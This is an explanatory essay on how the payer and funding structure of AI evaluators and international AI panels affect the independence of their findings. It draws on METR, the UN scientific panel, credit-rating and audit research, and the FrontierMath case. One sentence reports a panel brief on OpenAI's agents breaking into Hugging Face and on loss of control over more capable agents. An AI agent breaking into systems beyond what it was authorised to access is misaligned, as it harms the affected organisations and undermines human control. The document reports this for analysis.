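Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1, the forum's independence standard. Its employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Tom Cunningham, for instance, left OpenAI for METR and later worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but METR's checklist for the report doesn't show that he had recently worked there. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.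 Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

A disclosure period like the journal's would be a sensible compromise. It would let readers know about recent employers without barring experienced people from a field that has too few of them.

### METR's replies and its conflict policy

METR's strongest reply to the charge of direct financial dependence is that the companies it evaluates don't pay it. That answers the charge as far as cash is concerned.

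The free tokens METR receives weaken this reply. Gyges estimates that they are worth millions of dollars and points out that tokens are AI companies' main product. METR needs them to run the models, so it can't treat them as spare cash, but without them it would have to raise much more from donors or do less work. Anthropic can also end METR's access even if METR refuses its cash.

METR's conflict of interest policy deals mainly with people. METR says it reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest in its assessments. Bak-Coleman quotes a test that requires METR to write down the full details of any potential conflict among the staff on a risk assessment, along with what those people contributed. METR then asks whether a "reasonable person" outside the organization who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

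This test is broader than a list of forbidden relationships. It can cover a marriage, a close friendship or a conversation about a job, even if no form asks about them. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that one of its evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 checklist recorded a literally correct "No" for simultaneous employment. Readers learned about the conflict because METR disclosed more than that question required.

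Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. An evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid annoying its managers, even if every reader knows this. Readers would need to know which judgements the evaluator influenced and whether colleagues without the same conflict had checked them. That is especially hard when the developer has redacted much of the evidence, as Anthropic did in this assessment.

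METR also applies the test itself, so its staff have to imagine how an outsider would react. People who have spent years in a close community may find its friendships and career moves more normal than a stranger would. Bak-Coleman, an outsider, looked at the connections and trusted the evaluators less. Not everyone would agree with him, but METR can't settle the matter by consulting its own idea of a reasonable person.

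The wording Bak-Coleman quotes also applies to staff and doesn't mention donors. An assessment of Anthropic could disclose every staff member's friendships and former jobs but omit that a major donor owns Anthropic shares. METR could extend the test by publishing how much of its income comes from each large donor and asking those donors to declare their holdings in AI companies. Some might refuse, and METR would then have to choose between their money and fuller disclosure.

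Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly. The firm could see confidential donor records and examine staff relationships without publishing every private detail. METR would still pay its own reviewer, but the review would cost far less than evaluating a frontier model, and a firm with many other clients could afford to lose METR's business.

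## The case for voluntary state contributions to international panels

States can fund an international panel much as donors fund METR, by giving what they choose for as long as they choose. The main argument for voluntary contributions is that they let a panel start quickly. A treaty with compulsory payments could take years to negotiate and ratify. The UN's regular budget, funded by assessed contributions, already exists, but a new panel would have to compete for it with the UN's other work. The General Assembly cut that budget by about 7% for 2026.

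Voluntary funding also lets willing states go ahead when others object, because the objectors can decline to contribute. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, more than any other state, so a dispute over funding the panel from that budget could easily have delayed it.

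A panel that reviews existing research needs little money because it doesn't have to buy computing power or test models. If travel and hotels cost $5,000 for each of 40 members, a meeting costs $200,000, which any rich state could cover alone.

The UN panel has been fast, publishing its first report in July 2026, less than a year after the Assembly founded it. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives six to seven years for an assessment by the UN's climate panel and three for one by its biodiversity panel. Funding explains only part of the difference, since governments review those two panels' drafts and approve their summaries.

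### How the UN panel works

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't join. Members serve as individuals and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

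The resolution gives the panel no new money from the UN budget. It asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support "within existing resources and mandates", so UN offices must do the work alongside their other duties. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with help from other UN agencies. Member states had been unwilling to give that office the job, according to Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. UN bodies compete for donors and mandates, and governments wanted to keep that rivalry from affecting the science.

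The secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review the panel's findings. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting. They answer to the panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The university gets nothing from the UN's regular budget, so their salaries probably come from donations of some kind.

The panel depends on voluntary contributions for most of its other costs. The resolution encourages states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to give, and calls for their contributions to be public. It doesn't cap contributions, restrict earmarking or exclude AI companies.

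In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund set up by eBay's founder, for financial and in-kind support. The secretariat wrote that the panel could not have done its work without them. The report gives no amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the four donors contributed equally or one paid for nearly everything.

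The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly in June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio called in-person meetings vital and asked states to keep paying for them. The panel held only one before the July report, in Madrid in April, perhaps as part of Spain's contribution. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on the founding resolution. A small group of active states can do a lot for a panel like this, although nothing suggests that Spain tried to influence the text.

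Bengio also said that the members look for consensus when they disagree, but that no one can veto a conclusion most of the others support. Before publication, each member could read the whole report and have an objection printed at the end, but nobody had one printed. Ressa told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people makes a text more moderate, and that the report reflects the minimum level of the panel's concern.

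The panel has since published shorter briefs. The first, in September, examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's findings that basic cybersecurity had been neglected and that stopping this attack did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. A panel with a six-year cycle could not have responded within months. Another brief, listed in November as UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, covers what countries need in order to benefit from AI. The next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

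Under the resolution, the Assembly may decide at a review scheduled for 2027 whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. By then the panel may have produced only one full annual report. A donor considering a five-year pledge therefore can't be sure the panel will last that long.

### The International AI Safety Report

The UK set up a simpler arrangement after it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. It commissioned Bengio to lead an international review of the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and based the secretariat in its AI institute, AISI. The UK government (2025) said in January that it would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home, and that the choice would depend partly on talks at the UN and among the government AI institutes.

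The host has power over the work because it employs the staff, organises the meetings and manages the timetable. The original plan was for two versions in 2024, but the second came out in January 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. The secretariat also had to explore how the reports could continue after 2024, so British officials helped decide whether there would be another report.

The host's location can also affect who gets heard. In the 2024 interim report, the UK government listed five British organisations that the secretariat thanked for support and comments, including AISI, which hosted the secretariat. Asking nearby experts for advice is not improper, but a secretariat in Nairobi would probably have asked different people.

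The UK government does not control the conclusions of the international scientific report on advanced AI. Its *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* made the chair ultimately responsible for the report, gave the chair the final say over it, and ruled out policy recommendations. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report, and the independent experts, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content.

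Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated someone to advise the report's chair. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* shows that countries chose different kinds of advisers. France nominated a government official, its national AI coordinator, while India nominated a university professor, Balaraman Ravindran. These advisers can press their views on the chair, but they can't veto any of the report's text.

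The weakest point is the secretariat's dependence on one government. A British minister who disliked the report couldn't order Bengio to change it, but could stop paying the people who help produce it. Bengio might then find another host, since the experts and their methods would still be available, but an edition could easily be late or fail to appear.

British money also supports the UN panel indirectly, through the Safety Report. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of AI's risks and impacts. Bengio leads both projects, and Ravindran sits on the UN panel as well. Using the synthesis saves the panel a lot of work. But because the two projects share material and people, a mistake or a narrow choice of evidence in one report can pass into the other, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate groups.

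### The network of government institutes

Government AI institutes cooperate through a network with an even lighter structure. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They formed it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK coordinates it in 2026.

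The members have announced no common budget. Each institute pays its own staff and does its share of any joint project. In a 2025 exercise on testing AI agents, for example, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. Several institutes ran tests in their own languages. When the network began, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but they planned to spend it through their own programmes.

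This is enough money for the members to agree on methods. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes what they agreed after workshops in San Diego in 2025. Evaluators should state what a test is for, report each test separately, explain the uncertainty in the results and give others enough detail to repeat the work. The members also agreed that safeguards may perform differently across languages and cultures. They had not agreed on which measurements to prioritise when money, people and time are short.

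Shared methods help even an institute that can't afford many tests, because it can interpret another institute's results with more confidence. But the network can't hire permanent staff, buy computing for a member that lacks it, or commission a test that every member thinks someone else should pay for. If Kenya wants to know how a new model behaves in Swahili, it has to find the money itself or persuade another member to help. The network would survive the loss of any one member, but it would lose that member's testers, and if a coordinator left, someone else would have to take over the meetings and documents.

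### Three ways to pay for a panel

The table compares the main designs. The UN panel is closest to a voluntary trust fund, although its donors may not pay into a single pool.

| Design | Who decides | Largest payer | If one state stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions, as in the UN's regular budget | The General Assembly sets the budget and each state's share, formally by a two-thirds majority but usually by consensus | The US, at 22%, followed by China, at about 20% | The state still owes the money and can eventually lose its vote, but the UN can't force it to pay |
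| Voluntary trust fund | Each donor sets its own gift; the fund's rules determine who approves spending | Whichever donor gives most; unknown for the UN panel | The fund loses that state's gift, and other donors may replace it |
| Single host, as with the International AI Safety Report | The host sets the secretariat's budget; the chair decides the content | The host, which pays for nearly all of the secretariat | If the host stops, the work pauses until another state takes over |

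Suppose a panel costs $3 million a year. Under the UN's scale of assessments, the US would owe $660,000 and China about $600,000. The poorest states, which pay the minimum share of 0.001%, would owe $30 each. If three states shared the cost equally through a trust fund, each would pay $1 million, and the panel would lose a third of its income if one left. A single host would pay the full $3 million, and the panel would lose all its income if the host left.

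Assessed contributions look best on these figures because they give every state a stake in the panel at a price it can afford, but they also expose the panel's budget to unrelated disputes. The UN doesn't keep each programme's dues in a separate account, so if the US withheld its payment over another issue, the UN might have to slow spending across many programmes, including the panel. A trust fund keeps a panel's money apart from those disputes, but its main weakness is having too few donors.

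The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, from which the US withdrew in January 2026, has both a trust fund for voluntary contributions and support units for its authors that individual governments host and pay for. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. A government that has given nothing can still object to a sentence, so a state's influence over the text doesn't depend on its contribution.

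During the negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted to give governments a limited role in guiding it, and richer countries strongly opposed this. The resolution left most of the panel's procedures open because states couldn't agree on more detail. The experts therefore have a lot of freedom, but states that don't give money have few formal ways to influence the panel after appointing its members.

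### Rich donors and poor states

Critics of voluntary funding worry that it gives rich states more influence, since they can afford to give. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel warns that a few rich economies and companies hold too much power over AI, yet depends on three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They say this is not evidence that donors have captured the panel, but they object that it has published neither the amounts and conditions of the gifts nor its members' declarations of interest. Dignum wants the panel to work, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

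Members' connections have also caused trouble. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures.

Defenders can point out that seats on the panel don't depend on donations. China and the US each have two nationals on it, the maximum, though neither government is among the named donors. Japan and Spain, which are donors, have one each. About half of the members are from the main bloc of developing states, and eight are from Africa. Regional balance is one of the criteria for choosing members, so an expert from a poor country can join even if that country contributes nothing.

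A seat on the panel is worth less to someone who can't afford to attend its meetings. Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their technological capacity, as Euronews (2026) reported, but that requires someone to pay for travel. The resolution encourages donors to offer travel support for people from developing countries. At $5,000 a trip, sending 20 members to two meetings a year would cost $200,000. At the Madrid meeting, members discussed the report's structure and created the small group that later handled urgent editorial decisions. Someone who missed it could still comment on drafts, but would have had less say in what they covered.

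Limits on earmarking are still only a proposal. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a pool, so that no government's gift can be matched to a particular output. This would keep the panel from relying on earmarked gifts as heavily as the World Health Organization does. The panel could start by refusing money tied to a topic and publishing the terms of every gift. Some donors might then give less, and the panel isn't in a strong position to bargain. In a 2025 report on funding AI skills and computing in poorer countries, the United Nations found that progress "remains uneven and is not guaranteed" despite many funding announcements.

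Travel support also doesn't pay for members' time. Most of them attended two or three meetings a week while preparing the first report, and the resolution doesn't provide for salaries. A researcher at a large company may be able to do panel work during paid hours, while a lecturer in Burkina Faso may have to fit it around a full teaching load. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. If those companies let them work on the panel in office hours, they are giving the panel in-kind support that doesn't appear in its list of donors. A pooled fund could reduce the imbalance by paying universities in poorer countries to release their staff for a day or two each week.

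## Does the source of money change the findings?

Every source of money gives someone a reason to prefer certain results, but an evaluator may report the truth anyway. People disagree most about evaluations that developers pay for. Defenders say an evaluator depends on its reputation, because approval from a firm known for passing dangerous models is worth nothing. Critics say evaluators usually care more about winning the next contract.

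People have had the same argument for decades about credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The borrowers pay the largest agencies for their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, quote a chief executive of the agency Moody's as saying "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important". The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that payment by borrowers gives markets a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or a government would. The institute found that, among the mortgage securities involved in the 2008–09 financial crisis, those with higher ratings had still defaulted less often over ten years.

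That is a fairly easy test to pass. If an agency rated every bond two grades too high, the highest-rated bonds would still default least often, but investors would have underestimated the risk of all of them.

### When shading a report pays

An evaluator shades a report when it makes a finding sound milder than the evidence supports. Leaving conscience aside, this pays when

*income saved > chance of exposure × cost of exposure*

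Suppose a developer's contract is worth $20 million in profit to an evaluator over five years. A harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 60%, so softening it saves the evaluator $10 million on average. If getting caught would cost $80 million in lawsuits and lost clients, softening the report pays whenever the chance of getting caught is below 12.5%. At 5%, the expected cost is $4 million, and the evaluator comes out $6 million ahead. At 20%, the expected cost is $16 million, and the evaluator loses $6 million.

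Defenders of developer payment in effect claim that evaluators who shade their findings are likely to be exposed, and that exposure is very expensive. This is more plausible for some evaluators than for others. A small evaluator with $15 million to lose can't suffer an $80 million loss, so it would gain from shading unless the chance of exposure were above about two in three. A firm as large as Accenture has far more to lose, but its other business with Anthropic also gives it more income to protect.

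The chance of exposure depends on how soon the truth comes out. Becker and Milbourn point out that feedback on credit ratings is slow and imprecise, because defaults are infrequent and may come years after the rating. Feedback on AI evaluations could be even slower. An evaluator that wrongly says a model can't write working malware may look wrong within weeks, but one that underestimates a 1% chance of catastrophe probably never will.

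A client's money can influence evaluators without any deliberate calculation on their part. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997) that auditors who are closely involved with a client's interests can't stay impartial even when they try. An honest evaluator may find the client's explanation of an awkward result more convincing than someone with no ties to the client would.

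### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visit each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and send their report to the plant and the state regulator. The plants in the study normally chose and paid the private firms that audited them.

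The system had safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, when a proper one cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

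*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the reformed system and kept the rest under the existing one.

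| | Normal system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool that the researchers raised |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average, agreed with the plant | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

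Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the normal system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second reading in both groups. Auditors in the normal system did especially badly on soot and dust from boiler chimneys. They reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. They also seem to have favoured numbers that wouldn't attract attention, placing 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the repeat readings.

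Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings in the normal system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the change, because some firms worked in both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one. Auditors' readings for soot and dust still bunched below the limit more than the repeat readings did, so some false reporting continued.

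Pollution itself also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. For one common measure of water pollution, that difference would be about 43 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater got no further treatment, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

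Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an accurate report posed the greatest risk to them. An honest AI evaluation would similarly do more good if a regulator were ready to act on it. The researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 a plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

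The researchers introduced the new payer, random assignment and back-checks together, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if only the payer changed. They thought 473 plants were too few to test each part separately, and that some parts wouldn't work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor paid generously from a central pool could keep the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business with a reputation for leniency.

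Checking the auditors' work seems to have mattered in its own right. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution in the reformed system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Auditors in the normal system also became more accurate after a recent back-check. These comparisons weren't randomized, so they are weaker evidence than the main result, but they suggest that a pooled fund for AI evaluation would be less effective if nobody checked the evaluators' work.

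Checking AI evaluators' work would also be harder. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer system if the developer gives it the same model and enough computing power. But there is no agreed way to measure the chance that people will lose control of a model's successors, so a second team can't check an estimate of that risk by repeating the measurement.

### Who pays for credit ratings

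The history of credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, but its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P switched.

While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it switched to charging borrowers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Since Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout, a general change in the economy or in the quality of bonds can't easily explain the rise. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the borrower probably paid higher fees or because it had more to gain from a better rating.

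The effect was fairly small. Jiang and colleagues estimated that ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered a borrower's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. The study shows that ratings rose when the payer changed, but a comparison with Moody's can't by itself show that S&P's older, lower ratings were more accurate.

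*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) checked the accuracy of ratings against defaults. Companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but were no less likely to default. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest. If the same thing happened with AI evaluators, a developer's later reports from the same evaluator would deserve more suspicion than the first.

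Rating agencies paid by investors can also favor the people who pay them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors, tends to upgrade bonds that pay higher interest. Many investors have to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them hold less capital against a high-interest bond. Any payer whose own costs depend on a rating may want it to be biased in their favor. For AI, that could include a government that has already bought the model being evaluated.

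Becker and Milbourn tested whether competition disciplines credit rating agencies by studying Fitch's growth as a rival to S&P and Moody's. Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less informative about the bonds' value.

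S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, for industries where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn suggest that an agency protects its reputation partly to earn high profits later. A new rival reduces those profits, so the agency has less to lose from exposure. Competition may also raise the income that an agency saves by shading its ratings, since an unhappy client can go elsewhere. This is a serious problem for proposals that rely on competition between licensed AI verifiers to keep standards high.

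Later research is less clear. Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the same market in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) and found no link between Fitch's share and ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. A study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. It also found that pressure from regulators made agencies less inclined to inflate ratings to win business. Competition probably does some harm in some markets, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on who pays.

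### Drug and device studies

Medical research has by far the most comparisons of studies by funding source. Drug companies pay for many of the studies of their own products, and Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether those studies reach different results. Its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with others.

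| Outcome | Company-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

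If half of the studies without company sponsorship had favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the company-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion, because its interval runs from far fewer favourable results to nearly three times as many.

The company-sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most standard measures of quality, and they did better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. Their researchers may have influenced the results when they chose which drug to compare with the sponsor's and at what dose, or when they decided what to publish.

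Companies' better results could also be partly due to good judgement about which drugs to test. Large trials are expensive, so companies tend to pay for one only after a drug has done well in smaller studies.

That can't explain what Heres and colleagues found in 2006, when they reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug. Different companies' trials of the same pairs of drugs reached opposite conclusions, hence the paper's title, *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The drugs can't all be better than each other, so the most likely explanation is that the sponsors influenced the trials.

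An AI evaluator could make a client's model look safer without falsifying any numbers. When testing whether the model can plan a cyberattack, for example, it could give the model an hour and basic tools rather than a week and the best tools available, then report the result truthfully. Readers who saw only the score would not know how much that choice affected it.

### Bank examiners and company auditors

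Banks can't freely choose their examiners, but many banks in the United States fund their supervisors. State banking agencies get much of their money from fees on the banks they supervise. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) also examine state-chartered banks, but don't charge them for routine examinations.

State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered US banks on a fixed timetable, and score each bank from 1 (best) to 5. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, and states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones had more bank failures.

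The researchers linked state examiners' leniency to their greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources, although fees could produce the same pattern. They found no support for explanations based on examiners' self-interest, such as hoping for a job at a bank. A state official may be lenient with a struggling bank because its closure would hurt local businesses, whoever pays the official's salary. A national AI institute could be similarly lenient with a developer that employs thousands of people in its country.

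Kisin and Manela looked at fees more directly in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014). Federal banking agencies that charge fees set them according to a bank's assets, and the rate on each extra dollar changes at certain sizes. Banks just above and just below one of these sizes are otherwise similar, so a difference in how supervisors treat them more likely comes from the fees. The researchers concluded that higher fees led to more lenient supervision, and that banks responded by taking more risk.

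The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that Congress later abolished, is an extreme example. It was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12% to 15% of its income. A US Senate investigation reported in 2011 that the agency's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008. The agency did very little to force the bank to correct them, and the bank collapsed in September 2008. A study of the examiners' findings alone would have missed this leniency.

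The best evidence on the other side comes from company auditing. When an auditor doubts that a client can survive the next year, it should add a "going concern" warning to its report. Clients want to avoid these warnings because they can drive away lenders and customers. If higher fees made auditors more lenient, they would warn less often about the clients that pay them most.

In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that neither audit fees nor consulting fees made auditors significantly less likely to issue a warning about financially distressed American companies. Craswell, Stokes and Laughton found a similar result for Australia in *Auditor independence and fee dependence* (2002). In *Does size matter?* (2000), Reynolds and Francis found that American audit offices were somewhat stricter with the clients they depended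 on most for income.

DeFond and colleagues think that the risk of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs what auditors could gain by pleasing a client. If a company goes bankrupt six months after an auditor raised no concerns, everyone can see it, and investors who lost money have a reason to sue. AI evaluators currently face much less of this pressure, because a lenient evaluation rarely leads to such a visible failure or to a lawsuit.

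These studies also can't show what auditors would do if somebody else paid them. Every auditor was paid by the company it audited, so the researchers could only compare larger fees with smaller ones. If the whole profession were slightly too lenient because clients pay, comparing fees wouldn't reveal it. In Gujarat and at S&P, by contrast, the payer changed. The auditing results have also become less consistent. Blay and Geiger found in 2013 that American auditors were less likely to warn about clients that went on to pay them higher fees.

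Overall, the evidence supports the critics more than the defenders, but it doesn't show that a paid evaluator will always bias its reports. The effects range from a fifth of a rating category at S&P to false readings for more than a quarter of measurements in Gujarat. They seem worst where mistakes stay hidden and the client can easily find another evaluator.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

AI evaluation has no study comparable to these, but there is a well-known case in which a developer funded a benchmark and then announced a record score on it. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

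Around the same day, Epoch AI first publicly disclosed that OpenAI had supported the work. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and some learned of it only when a contractor for Epoch AI complained online in January 2025.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch AI had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI was also preparing 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI, so that it could check the results independently.

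In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's December score. The difference doesn't show that the December score was false or that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests differed. The released model wasn't the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and Epoch AI had used an updated set of problems.

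Epoch AI also published a result that embarrassed the company that had paid for the benchmark, which counts in its favour. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's money changed a score. But the secrecy about the funding and OpenAI's access to the solutions gave people good reason to doubt a result that may well have been correct. If Epoch AI had named its funder in November, contributors could have considered that when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have considered it when OpenAI announced the 25% score.

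### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

Anthropic did not pay METR for the assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026, but it had a great deal of control over what readers could see. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

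METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one, new abilities could arrive faster than the company can develop safeguards for them. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's claim applied only to well-specified tasks, and METR said a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising.

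The main public evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved on it about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty.

None of this suggests that METR was trying to please Anthropic. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup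 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Readers of the public version couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions hid most of the key evidence from readers. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

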